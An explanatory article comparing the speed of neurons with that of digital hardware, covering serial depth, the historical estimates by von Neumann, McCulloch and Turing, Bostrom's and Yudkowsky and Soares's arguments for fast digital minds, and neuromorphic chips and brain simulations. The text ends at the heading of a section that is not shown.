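# The speed of neurons and the speed of digital hardware

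## What is being compared, and what "faster" can mean

The brain and the digital computer both process information by passing electrical signals through very large numbers of small elements. A neuron, the cell that carries signals in the brain, takes about a millisecond (a thousandth of a second) to send one electrical pulse. A computer chip's clock ticks about once every nanosecond (a billionth of a second). Some people conclude from this gap that a mind running on digital hardware would think thousands or even millions of times faster than a person. Others reply that a pulse and a tick are different kinds of event, so the ratio of their durations has little bearing on the speed of thought.

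### The neuron and the spike

A neuron collects input through branching fibres called dendrites and sends output along one long fibre, the axon. The axon's branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. At the most common kind of synapse, an arriving pulse makes the axon release a chemical into a tiny gap. The chemical opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane, charged particles flow in, and the cell's voltage shifts.

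*Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues on mathematical models of neurons, gives typical numbers for how a neuron fires. At rest, its voltage is about −65 millivolts. One input at an excitatory synapse (the kind that pushes the voltage up towards firing) adds roughly 1 millivolt, and the effect then fades. The neuron fires only when its voltage reaches a threshold about 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, so about 20 to 50 inputs have to arrive within a short window. The voltage then jumps by about 100 millivolts for one or two milliseconds. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to the next synapses.

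A neuron's spikes all look much the same, so it transmits information through their number and timing. For a short time after each spike, called the refractory period, no input, however strong, can trigger another, which limits how closely spikes can follow one another.

A spike therefore takes on the order of one millisecond. A whole neural step takes longer because it also includes the delay at the synapse and the wait for enough inputs to add up (the measurements are in the section on how long one neural step takes).

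### The transistor and the clock

A transistor is a switch with three terminals. The voltage on one controls whether current flows between the other two, and circuits treat a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. Engineers wire a few transistors together into a logic gate, which turns input bits into an output bit. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A gate needs a little time because its output has to charge or drain the wires and the other gates it feeds. Chip designers measure that time against a standard delay, which the University of Cambridge course page *Delay Estimation Formula* defines as the delay through an inverter (a gate that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1) driving four other inverters. In modern chips this standard delay is roughly ten picoseconds, or a hundredth of a nanosecond.

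A single gate does very little, so adding two numbers sends signals through a chain of gates, and different chains take different times to settle. Most chips coordinate the chains with a clock, a signal that switches between high and low at a fixed rate. At each tick, the chip's storage elements capture the values that have reached them and hold them steady while the gates in between work out the next ones. The interval between ticks, called the clock cycle, must be long enough for the slowest chain to settle. At 1 gigahertz, or a billion ticks a second, a cycle lasts one nanosecond, enough time for a signal to pass through dozens of gates in a row.

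Ordinary processors have run at a few gigahertz for a long time. The Cambridge page, written when chips were moving to 40–45 nanometre technology, notes that workstation processors no longer followed the earlier trend of rising clock frequencies. Manufacturers have since improved performance largely by making chips do more things at once, which is a different kind of speed from clock frequency.

### Latency and throughput

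Suppose a loaf of bread takes ten minutes to mix, an hour to rise and half an hour to bake, so it is ready after 100 minutes. These stages are serial, because each has to finish before the next can start. Now the bakery adds nine bakers and nine ovens. Loaves don't depend on one another, so the ten bakers can work in parallel and make ten loaves every 100 minutes instead of one. The bakery's throughput, the amount of work it finishes per unit of time, has gone up tenfold. Its latency, the time it takes to make a loaf from start to finish, has not changed, so a customer who wants a single loaf waits as long as before. To shorten that wait, the bakery needs a hotter oven, faster yeast or a recipe with fewer stages.

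It is easy to switch between the two quantities when comparing brains and computers. *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), an essay in *Nautilus* by the Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo, compares a personal computer's ten billion additions a second with the brain's maximum of about a thousand basic operations a second, a ratio of ten million. The first figure is a throughput. The computer can reach it only by running several additions in parallel, because a tenth of a nanosecond per addition is less than one clock cycle on any ordinary processor. The second figure is the rate of a single neuron or synapse, and a brain has about 100 billion neurons.

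Comparing throughput gives a very different answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of an exaflop, a billion billion mathematical operations a second, on 20 watts of power. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, needs 20 megawatts for the same rate. The brain's figure is rough, because neurons do not do arithmetic on written-out numbers and the conversion depends on how much arithmetic each synapse is assumed to do. But even if the figure is a thousand times too high, the brain still does about a hundred thousand times as many operations a second as Luo's personal computer.

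So a computer can be faster at a single operation without being faster in total. Neither measure is enough to determine the speed of thought, which depends on how long a chain of dependent operations takes.

### Serial depth, step time and T = D × t

*Parallel Algorithms*, a survey chapter by Blelloch and Maggs, defines the work of an algorithm as the total number of operations it performs, and its depth as the longest chain of dependencies among them. *The Work-Span Cost Model*, a set of lecture notes by Westrick (2025), explains that an operation can run only after the operations it depends on. The operations in the longest chain must therefore run one after another, however many processors there are.

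The length of that path is the serial depth, D. The time one step on it takes in a particular system is the step time, t, and it has to include getting the result to wherever the next step needs it. The shortest possible time to a result is then

T = D × t

The same relation holds, up to a constant factor, for circuits, which are networks of simple operations with no loops. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a circuit of depth d can run in time proportional to d if each operation has its own processor.

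The obvious way to add 1,024 numbers is to keep a running total, adding one number at a time. Each addition needs the total from the one before, so the serial depth is 1,023. Another method adds the numbers in pairs. The first round computes 512 sums at the same time, the second round pairs those to make 256, and the tenth round leaves a single total. The work is 1,023 additions with either method, but adding in pairs reduces the serial depth to 10.

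The number of adders in a machine limits how much of that drop the machine can use. The table assumes that every adder finishes one addition per round and that moving numbers takes no extra time.

| Adders | Rounds needed | Time at 1 millisecond a round | Time at 1 nanosecond a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | about 1 second | about 1 microsecond |
| 16 | 67 | 67 milliseconds | 67 nanoseconds |
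| 64 | 21 | 21 milliseconds | 21 nanoseconds |
| 512 | 10 | 10 milliseconds | 10 nanoseconds |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 milliseconds | 10 nanoseconds |

Any adders beyond 512 would be idle, since the first round contains only 512 pairs. With fewer adders, a result that Blelloch and Maggs present as Brent's theorem limits the number of rounds to at most about W/P + D, where W is the work and P is the number of processors. For 16 adders this limit is about 74 rounds, and the table gives 67. T = D × t is thus the limit that a machine's running time approaches as hardware is added.

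A parallel machine with slower steps can finish before a serial one. The parallel machine needs 10 rounds of additions and the serial machine needs 1,023 additions, so they finish together when the parallel machine's step takes about 102 times as long as the serial machine's. If an addition takes 1 nanosecond on the serial machine and 50 on the parallel machine, the parallel machine finishes in 500 nanoseconds, about half the serial machine's 1,023.

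If the slow machine takes a millisecond per step and the fast serial machine takes a nanosecond, the ratio of step times is a million, far past break-even, and the fast machine finishes first, in about 1 microsecond against 10 milliseconds. Its lead in time to the answer is a little under ten thousand, much smaller than its lead in step time. The lead also shrinks as the job grows. With 25 million numbers, the pairing method takes 25 rounds, so the slow machine needs 25 milliseconds, and the fast machine needs the same time for its 25 million additions. The slow machine must have 12.5 million adders to do this, which would be a great many for most computers but not for a brain. The fast machine could also have that many adders, which would restore the full factor of a million.

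### What counts as a step, and whose depth

The formula gives sensible answers only if D and t refer to the same kind of step. The adders above take two numbers at a time. An adder that took 32 at a time would add 1,024 numbers in two rounds, because 32 × 32 is 1,024. Neurons are more like the 32-input adder, since Luo's average for a mammalian neuron is about 1,000 inputs. Adding 1,000 inputs two at a time takes ten rounds, so one neural step does the job of about ten rounds of two-input addition, if the neuron is doing something like a plain sum. The neuron's result is much less precise, however. Luo puts the precision of most quantities in the nervous system at 1 part in 100 at best, against about 1 in 4 billion for a 32-bit number, and the threshold discards much of what the neuron has added up. Even so, one spike represents much more computation than one clock cycle.

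The chip's step time also depends on more than its clock speed. Fetching a number from main memory takes ten nanoseconds or more, which is many cycles on a modern processor. Blelloch and Maggs describe networks of processors by their latency, the time a message takes to cross the network, and their bandwidth, the rate at which processors can send messages into it. A chain of steps that repeatedly needs data from distant memory or another chip is delayed by that latency each time.

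The same sum had a depth of 1,023 by one method and 10 by another, so a task's depth needs a definition that doesn't depend on the method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the function, with a limit on the circuit's size. Without the limit, one could make any function shallow by writing out a huge table with the answer to every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so in practice people work with upper bounds.

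Some tasks seem to have no shallow method, meaning one with few sequential steps, of a reasonable size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that, under widely believed conjectures, one such task is planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions in sequence when chance affects the outcomes. Adding processors speeds up such a task only to a point. Beyond that, finishing sooner requires shorter steps, which chips have.

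### The dispute

Chips take much shorter steps than neurons, but how much faster a machine could think also depends on how many steps it needs. If its steps were a million times shorter than the brain's but it needed a thousand times as many for the same piece of thinking, it would think a thousand times faster. If it needed a million times as many, it would think at the same speed. Those who expect very fast digital minds think the machine will need about as many steps as the brain, or that engineers can reduce the number. Their critics doubt that a spike and a clock cycle are comparable steps. Even if this were settled, people could still disagree about how much faster thinking would speed up whole tasks, because thinking is only part of most tasks. For example, someone who works out an experiment in a second instead of a month still has to wait for the cells to grow.

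## Early comparisons of neurons and electronic parts

*First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), by the mathematician John von Neumann, describes a design for a computer that would keep its instructions in memory. It also compares the speeds of neurons, telegraph relays and vacuum tubes. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet moves. A vacuum tube switches a stream of electrons with no moving parts, and in early computers it did the job that transistors do now. Von Neumann returned to the comparison in a 1948 lecture and in a book published in 1958, after his death. His 1945 figures made the tube about a thousand times faster than the neuron, while the book made electronic parts 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Better electronics accounts for only part of the increase.

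### The EDVAC report and one operation at a time

Von Neumann treated the neuron as a switch. He used the simplified neuron of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had shown in 1943 how to describe the firing of nerve cells using logic. This neuron either fires or does not, and it responds to its input after a fixed delay. The model leaves out how a real neuron adds up inputs over time and how its threshold changes after it fires. Von Neumann put the delay of a human synapse at about a millisecond, the reaction time of a practical telegraph relay at ten milliseconds or more, and that of a vacuum tube at one microsecond. By these figures, a neuron was about ten times faster than a relay and a thousand times slower than a tube.

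To apply these speeds to the design of a machine, he worked through the multiplication of two eight-digit decimal numbers, which take 27 digits each in binary. Multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other takes 729 small steps. Collecting the results roughly doubles the count, so he estimated 1,000 to 1,500 steps in total. Relays doing these steps one after another would need 10 to 15 seconds. A fast desk calculator of the day took 10 seconds, so such a relay machine would have been pointless. Designers of relay machines therefore did as many steps as they could at the same time. Howard Aiken's method, for instance, adds the 27 partial results in pairs and finishes in five rounds. Adding 1,024 numbers this way takes ten rounds. Halving the time requires twice as many adders.

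With tubes, the same 1,000 to 1,500 steps take 1 to 1.5 milliseconds even when done one at a time. Von Neumann thought this was already so fast that the people supervising the machine would struggle to keep up. He also suspected that extra tubes would slow the machine down, because a more complicated circuit needs wider tolerances and so longer reaction times. He concluded that the machine should have as few parts as possible and should not do two operations at once if that would take many more parts. He wrote that the best design might turn out to be a compromise, but all previous thinking had gone towards parallel work, and he found it more instructive to work out the opposite approach in full.

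Neurons are faster than relays but slower than vacuum tubes. At a millisecond a step, a serial multiplication would take 1 to 1.5 seconds, which is too slow for a long calculation. By von Neumann's reasoning, parallel operation would therefore help a machine made of neurons for the same reason it helps one made of relays, and the brain has far more parts that can work in parallel.

### A thousandfold margin

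McCulloch made his own comparison in an address to American electrical engineers in early 1949. By his figures, a nerve cell starts a pulse about half a millisecond after the pulses that excite it arrive. He rated nerve cells as faster than electromagnetic relays, about as fast as thyratrons (gas-filled tubes that engineers used as switches) and about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes. He added that a nerve cell could sometimes send 200 pulses a second but usually averaged nearer 20.

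McCulloch didn't think the tubes' speed made them better than nerve cells. A tube computer with as many switches as a human head would not fit in a large building and would need Niagara Falls to power it. ENIAC, the big American tube computer of the time, had no more switches than a flatworm. Nerve cells were also cheap, lasted a lifetime and repaired themselves, and he told the engineers that computer designers would gladly swap their best relays for them. He counted being "not too fast" as another advantage of the cells. He was thinking of loops of cells that store a pattern by circulating it, where a slow part presumably holds a signal for longer.

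In the same address, McCulloch conjectured that a wave of activity swept the cortex, the brain's outer layer, about ten times a second, and that this was why people can see about ten separate shapes a second. A tenth of a second is 200 of his half-millisecond delays, so by his 1949 figures perception was already much slower than a single neuron.

Alan Turing (1950) noted that machine parts comparable to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than the cells did. He called this a "margin of safety" that could cover losses of speed arising in many ways. His paper proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. Turing thought machines probably didn't need to be any faster to play it, and that the real problem was programming them. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working at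 that rate for fifty years might finish the job.

Turing did not list the losses, but an obvious one is that a serial machine must do in sequence what nerve cells do at the same time. At one step per cell, imitating a thousand cells would use up a thousandfold speed margin, and the usual estimate for the brain was then ten billion cells. Turing's plan did not require imitating every cell. He expected a satisfactory player of the game to need only about a billion binary digits of storage, and he thought higher thinking used a very small fraction of the brain's capacity. Whether the margin was big enough depended on how much of the brain's activity a thinking machine would have to reproduce.

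### Reaction time or recovery time

In his 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann estimated that a nerve cell responds in perhaps half a millisecond. But he said that what "really matters" is the shortest time from one stimulation to complete recovery, when the cell can respond again, and this was at best about five milliseconds. Vacuum tubes in computers performed around a million actions a second, making them 5,000 times as fast. He reduced this ratio to 2,000 because tubes running at that rate almost never work without pauses.

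John von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), written as a set of lectures for Yale, describes the timing of a neuron's response. A pulse that reaches a synapse takes a few ten-thousandths of a second to produce a pulse in the next cell's axon. The cell is then fatigued. After about 5 milliseconds it can fire again, but only if the stimulus is much stronger than usual, and after about 15 milliseconds it responds normally. A neuron's reaction time is therefore between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² seconds, depending on whether it is measured until the new pulse appears or until the cell is ready for another. Transmitting the signal takes only one or two per cent of the full cycle.

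Von Neumann preferred the longer time, which includes recovery, because he was interested in what a part contributes to a machine. A cell that needs 15 milliseconds to recover can respond normally at most about 67 times a second, however quickly each response starts. He also counted recovery for tubes and transistors, giving them 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds. Dividing the neuron's roughly 10⁻² seconds by these times gives his factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

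| Source | Time for the neuron | Time for the electronic part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann, 1945 | synaptic delay, about 1 millisecond | tube, 1 microsecond | about 1,000 |
| von Neumann, 1948 | recovery, about 5 milliseconds | tube, 1 microsecond | 5,000, cut to 2,000 |
| McCulloch, 1949 | delay, about 0.5 milliseconds | tube, no figure | about 1,000 |
| Turing, 1950 | no figure | "modern machines", no figure | about 1,000 |
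| von Neumann, 1958 | recovery, about 10 milliseconds | tube or transistor, 0.1 to 1 microsecond | 10,000 to 100,000 |

If he had used the synaptic delay in 1958, the ratio would have been a few hundred to a few thousand. Measured by recovery time, a neuron is also no longer faster than a telegraph relay, which the book puts at about 10⁻² seconds.

Von Neumann's preference for recovery time over synaptic delay as the measure of a neuron's speed is questionable when applied to the speed of thought. Recovery time limits a cell's throughput, while the delay is a latency, and only latency adds up along a chain of dependent steps. One of his own examples is the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which by his account reorganises the image through three synapses in a row. Three delays of 0.3 milliseconds come to about 1 millisecond. Three recovery times come to 45 milliseconds,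 but a signal passing through the chain never waits for them, because it reaches a different cell at each step. Recovery matters much more in a computer that has to reuse a single adder at every step.

The delay alone is probably shorter than the whole step, though, because a cell may also have to wait for enough inputs. Von Neumann allowed for this with a "summation time", within which separate pulses count as simultaneous, but he gave no figure for it.

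He also expected electronic parts to reach 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ seconds within another decade. Compared with a neuron's recovery time of 10⁻² seconds, that would be one million to ten million times faster, the range people quote today.

### What von Neumann set against speed

Electronic parts were much faster than neurons, but they were also much larger and used far more energy. Von Neumann divided the volume of the brain, about a litre, by ten billion neurons and got 10⁻⁷ cubic centimetres for each. A few thousand transistors, packed as tightly as engineers could then manage, filled a cubic foot or more, or 10 to 100 cubic centimetres each. The brain gave off about 10 watts of heat, or a billionth of a watt per neuron, while a transistor gave off perhaps a tenth of a watt and a tube 5 to 10 watts. He estimated that the neuron was better by a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹ in both size and energy use.

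He then divided this advantage by the speed factor and found that, for the same volume or the same power, neurons could perform about 10,000 times as many actions a second as electronic parts. Transistors have shrunk so much since then that the volume figures are only of historical interest. The energy comparison still favours the brain, at least on the NIST estimate.

On von Neumann's figures, the brain could perform 10 to 100 times as many actions a second as a large computer because it had many more parts, even though each was far slower. A large machine of the 1950s had 3,000 to 30,000 active parts, and 10,000 of them switching at full speed would perform 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ actions a second. Ten billion neurons firing up to 100 times a second would produce up to 10¹² pulses a second. He thought this way of counting might underestimate the neuron. Some cells seemed to respond only to particular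 combinations of synapses, and in that case one should count synapses as parts, which would raise the number by another factor of 10 to 100.

### Parallel working and depth

From these factors von Neumann inferred that an efficient brain, which has many slow parts, should take in as many items as possible at once and process them together. An efficient computer, with fewer but faster electronic parts, would tend to do one thing at a time, as the EDVAC was meant to.

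*Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), a reader's account of von Neumann's book, attributes the brain's different design to its slowness alone, because a serial machine with parts as slow as neurons would take eons to do the brain's calculations. That is a fair conclusion, since a single part acting 100 times a second would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 300 years, to match the 10¹² pulses that the whole brain could produce in one second. But von Neumann also based his argument for parallel working on neurons' small size and low energy use, which make it possible to have so many of them.

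His figures fit both of today's readings of the speed gap. Individual electronic parts in 1958 were up to 100,000 times faster than neurons and still improving. But a machine that performed one operation at a time, each lasting a microsecond, would need about twelve days to process those 10¹² pulses, and more than a day even at a tenth of a microsecond per operation. These estimates assume that every neuron fires at its maximum rate, which makes the machine look too slow, and that one operation can stand in for one pulse, which probably makes it look too fast.

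Von Neumann did not think that serial and parallel work were freely interchangeable. Because operations depend on one another, making a serial procedure parallel may be impossible or may require a different method. Making a parallel procedure serial requires more memory, because the machine has to store earlier results while it performs later operations. He admitted that this undermined his own figure of 10,000, which is based on counting every action equally, wherever it falls in a calculation.

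His last argument concerns the length of the chains. What he called "arithmetical depth" is serial depth counted in arithmetical operations, and his "logical depth" is the same chain counted in the smaller logical steps that make up each operation. Long chains need precise numbers because later operations can amplify earlier errors. If each operation increases an error by 5 per cent, 425 operations in a row multiply it by a billion. Computers of the time therefore carried ten or twelve decimal places. A nerve, he observed, conveys a quantity by its firing rate, usually between 50 and 200 pulses a second, and this allows a precision of only two or three decimals. He concluded that the brain must work with less arithmetical and logical depth than ordinary mathematics, and he offered the retina's three synapses as an example. (Later writers reached a similar limit from timing alone, which is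 the subject of the hundred-step argument.)

Low precision is good evidence against long chains of calculation with firing rates, but it does not rule out long chains of all-or-none steps. Errors build up only if each step passes them on, and McCulloch had told the engineers in 1949 that every relay sharpens digital signals again. A neuron that sends either a full pulse or none does something similar. Von Neumann himself said that the nervous system gives up arithmetical precision for logical reliability, since one lost pulse barely changes a firing rate.

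People can do long calculations on paper or in their heads. Von Neumann suggested that the mathematics we consciously use may be a secondary language that runs on top of the brain's own. He compared it to a "short code", a set of instructions that makes one computer imitate another. A single instruction in a short code can set off several operations in the underlying machine. If he was right, one conscious step may take many neural steps, and we could not work out how many neurons had to fire in sequence to produce a proof by counting its lines.

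## The case that digital minds would think vastly faster

Von Neumann expected electronic parts to become a million to ten million times faster than neurons, and they did. Some writers on AI treat this gap as a guide to how fast a digital mind could think. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more cautious version in 2025. They reduced the gap by a factor of a thousand and still concluded that digital minds would think vastly faster.

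### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's book lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over brains, starting with the speed of their parts. AI Impacts, in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, reproduces the passage. Bostrom puts a neuron's peak firing rate at about 200 Hz and a microprocessor's clock at about 2 GHz, a ratio of ten million. (The section on how long one neural step takes looks at where the 200 Hz comes from.)

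In that passage, he argues that slow parts force the brain to work in parallel, so it can't do long serial calculations quickly. By his estimate, anything the brain does in under a second uses at most about a hundred sequential operations. If a calculation needed a billion steps, each depending on the one before, a brain doing 200 steps a second would take 58 days even if it never made a mistake. A processor doing one step per cycle would take half a second. He does not infer there that a digital mind would think ten million times faster.

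Bostrom says many of the most useful algorithms are hard to run in parallel, and he thinks many cognitive tasks would go far better if a mind could combine the brain's parallel pattern-matching with fast serial processing. Computers can already run long serial calculations, so this part of his case requires only that such a machine also do what brains do at a tolerable speed. It does not depend on a spike and a clock cycle being equivalent.

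He also compares communication speeds. Axons carry spikes at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres a second, about 2.5 million times as fast. For a signal to cross a brain and return within 10 milliseconds, the brain's volume can be at most about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system with the same time limit could be the size of a dwarf planet.

However, a machine cannot use this whole advantage for both size and speed. If it thinks a million times faster than a human and the delays between its parts are to stay the same relative to its thinking, the 10 milliseconds must shrink to 10 nanoseconds. Light covers 3 metres in that time, so the machine can be at most 1.5 metres across if signals are to make a round trip. At ten thousand times human speed, the limit is 150 metres.

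### Speed superintelligence

Bostrom calls a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, a speed superintelligence. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a brain closely enough to do what the brain does, running on fast hardware. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), Bostrom imagines emulations running at 10,000 and at a million times the speed of a biological brain. The time that passes for such a mind is the time outside multiplied by that factor.

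| Time outside | Time for a mind at 10,000× | Time for a mind at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 1 hour | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| 8-hour working day | 9.1 years | 913 years |
| 24 hours | 27 years | 2,700 years |

Bostrom says the slower of the two could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. It would need 3.6 seconds to read a book that takes a person ten hours. A thesis that takes a person five years at 2,000 working hours a year would take it one hour, which is less than the afternoon Bostrom allows. The faster one could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day, which is close to the 913 years in the table.

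He also describes how the world would look to a mind running at 10,000×, with a dropped teacup sinking towards the carpet for several hours. A fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, so it would actually seem to last about an hour and a quarter. Such a mind would spend most of its time waiting if it depended on outside events. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the book, mentions Bostrom's suggestion that it might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

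The same notes describe two other kinds of superintelligence besides speed superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do at all. Speeding up one mind can help more than adding minds. Ten people searching the internet for one fact will find it only a little sooner than one person, while one person running at ten times the speed will find it in a tenth of the time. A fast mind can also do the parts of a divisible job one after another, so it can match a group with the same total capacity, except where the group gains from its members' different knowledge.

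### A thousand operations per spike

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that building superhuman AI would be catastrophic. Its first chapter compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which they say fire at most a hundred times a second. They conclude that even if the work of one spike took a thousand transistor operations, an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person. At a billion operations a second, a transistor could do the work of a million spikes a second, which is 10,000 times as many as a neuron firing at 100 Hz.

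The book's online supplement, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, spells out the assumptions:

- Hundreds of transistors represent how strongly a single neuron is firing.
- All of those transistors have to change state 1,000 times, one change after another, for every spike. Yudkowsky and Soares picture a pulse whose strength depends on 999 separate interactions along its route.
- Each change affects the next in a way that no hard-wired circuit can shortcut.
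- The hardware is no better than what existed in 2025.

They call these assumptions very generous, and the assumed length of the chain probably is. Simply summing a neuron's inputs takes about ten rounds of addition, which would use only a small part of the allowance even if each round took several clock cycles. They also allow only one transistor flip per nanosecond, far fewer than a chip can perform in sequence in that time. But the calculation leaves no time for fetching data from memory or from another chip, an omission that critics emphasize.

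The thousand transistor operations are only those that must happen in sequence, and the argument assumes enough transistors to do the rest at the same time. The total might well be in the millions for a neuron with thousands of synapses.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about how fast the abstract work of human-style thinking could be done in principle. Their figure of a thousand is not a prediction of what it would take to simulate a neuron down to its neurotransmitters, let alone its proteins or atoms. They describe a simple device in which each neuron is either firing or not, and hard-wired circuits work out which neurons fire next. It would run at transistor speed, but they doubt it could do a brain's work, because real spikes rise and fade at different rates. It also could not learn, because its rules would be fixed.

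The largest omission is the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists have not agreed on how many transistors this takes, but that they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain were much longer than a thousand flips, which is a guess. If the computation took another thousand operations in series, the factor would fall from 10,000 to 5,000, which would hardly matter to their case. Only a chain thousands of times longer would overturn it.

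If N is the number of serial operations needed to do the work of one neural step, then

speed-up = duration of the neural step ÷ (N × duration of one operation)

The table uses one nanosecond per operation. Its last two columns use neural steps of 10 milliseconds, the equivalent of Yudkowsky and Soares's 100 Hz, and 1 millisecond, von Neumann's 1945 figure for the synaptic delay.

| Serial operations per neural step | Time on the machine | Speed-up over a 10 ms step | Speed-up over a 1 ms step |
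|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | 10 | 1 |

All of these figures assume that the machine takes as many neural-sized steps to complete a thought as the brain does.

### Silicon neurons

Engineers at Heidelberg University have built chips on which model neurons run much faster than real ones. The chips, called BrainScaleS, are neuromorphic, meaning that their design imitates the nervous system. Each model neuron has its own small analog circuit, in which currents charge and drain a capacitor much as they do a cell membrane. The circuit's voltage therefore follows the model neuron's equations continuously, whereas an ordinary computer calculates the voltage step by step.

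The speed began as a side effect of making the analog circuits more precise. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), the engineers ran their transistors with large currents to gain that precision. Because a large current fills a small capacitor quickly, the circuits could not be made as slow as living neurons, and they ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. The first-generation system, described in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017), ran 10,000 times faster.

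The current generation, BrainScaleS-2, runs at about 1,000 times biological speed. *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026) gives its capacity as 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses per chip. That is 256 synapses per neuron, while a cortical neuron has thousands. An analog circuit runs continuously and cannot pause to simulate several neurons in turn, so a bigger network needs more chips.

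Spikes then have to travel between chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds, which they regard as the most important thing to optimise. At a thousandfold speed-up, this delay corresponds to about a millisecond for the model neurons, roughly a biological synaptic delay. At 10,000×, it would be about 10 milliseconds, long enough to distort the timing of many networks. The multi-chip system will hold about 12,000 neurons when fully equipped.

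These chips are the best physical evidence for the view that digital minds would think vastly faster. Each circuit adds up inputs over time, fires at a threshold and recovers, so the comparison is between whole neural steps, and silicon is still 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. That is well short of ten million times, even though the chips' digital parts run at ordinary clock speeds.

### Simulated brain tissue

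Digital simulations of brain tissue are much slower. Most of the competition for speed has used a model that Potjans and Diesmann proposed in 2014, which represents all the neurons beneath one square millimetre of the cortex's surface: 77,169 simple neurons with about 300 million synapses. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) recount its history in *Constructive community race*. At first, a computer took several minutes to simulate one second of activity. SpiNNaker, a machine built for such models, reached real time in 2019. In 2023, a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips ran the model 20 times faster than real time.

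In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) raised the record to 22.7 times real time, using four Graphcore processors designed for machine learning. With eight processors, the best speed fell to 15.6 times real time because communication took more time than the extra hardware saved.

Larger and more detailed models run slower than real time. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model had nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments. It ran 32 times slower than real time. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire this was impressive, since simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower.

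| System | What it runs | Speed relative to life |
|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS, first generation | analog model neurons | 10,000× faster |
| BrainScaleS-2 | analog model neurons, 512 per chip | 1,000× faster |
| Four Graphcore processors (Schöfmann and colleagues) | 1 mm² of cortex | 22.7× faster |
| 35 reprogrammable chips, 2023 | 1 mm² of cortex | 20× faster |
| One graphics card, 2023 | 1 mm² of cortex | 3.7× faster |
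| Fugaku, 2025 | whole mouse cortex, detailed neurons | 32× slower |

The digital machines spend most of their time moving data. In the Graphcore run, updating the neurons' voltages took the least time of any phase, and delivering spikes to their targets took the most. Each processor core handled about 13 neurons and had to look up the synapses of every arriving spike. The program also advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of model time, and the cores must exchange spikes before the next step can begin. To run 100 times faster than real time, which many modellers want, a machine would need to finish each step in a microsecond. Senk and colleagues note that an older network link between computers takes 5 microseconds just to deliver a message, and a modern one takes half a microsecond.

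On an analog chip, by contrast, the circuits for all the neurons work at once, with no stored voltages to fetch and update. But this approach needs more hardware and is less flexible. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the square-millimetre model would need more than 2,000 BrainScaleS-2 chips.

The Graphcore figures put a present-day simulation near the last row of the earlier table, the one for a million operations. At 22.7 times real time, 10 milliseconds of model time take 0.44 milliseconds, or about 800,000 cycles of the processors' 1.85 GHz clock. Most of those cycles come from the way the simulator works, so the total is little guide to the shortest possible chain. Still, it is 800 times as many as Yudkowsky and Soares allowed.

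Communication becomes harder as models grow. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in a human brain, on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in China. The paper did not report a speed relative to real time. The messages carrying spikes averaged 357 bytes, but the links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes, so the team put much of its engineering work into bundling messages.

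The slow simulations are stronger evidence against Bostrom's emulation than against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Neuroscientists simulate individual synapses in tiny time steps because they want to study the tissue, and an emulation may need similar detail to preserve a particular mind. A digital mind designed from scratch would not need that detail. An emulation would also have to run at a scale that no fast system has yet reached. The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, some 270,000 times as many as the square-millimetre model, and BrainScaleS has so far run only a scaled-down version of that model at 10,000 times biological speed.

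## The case that clock speed does not measure speed of thought

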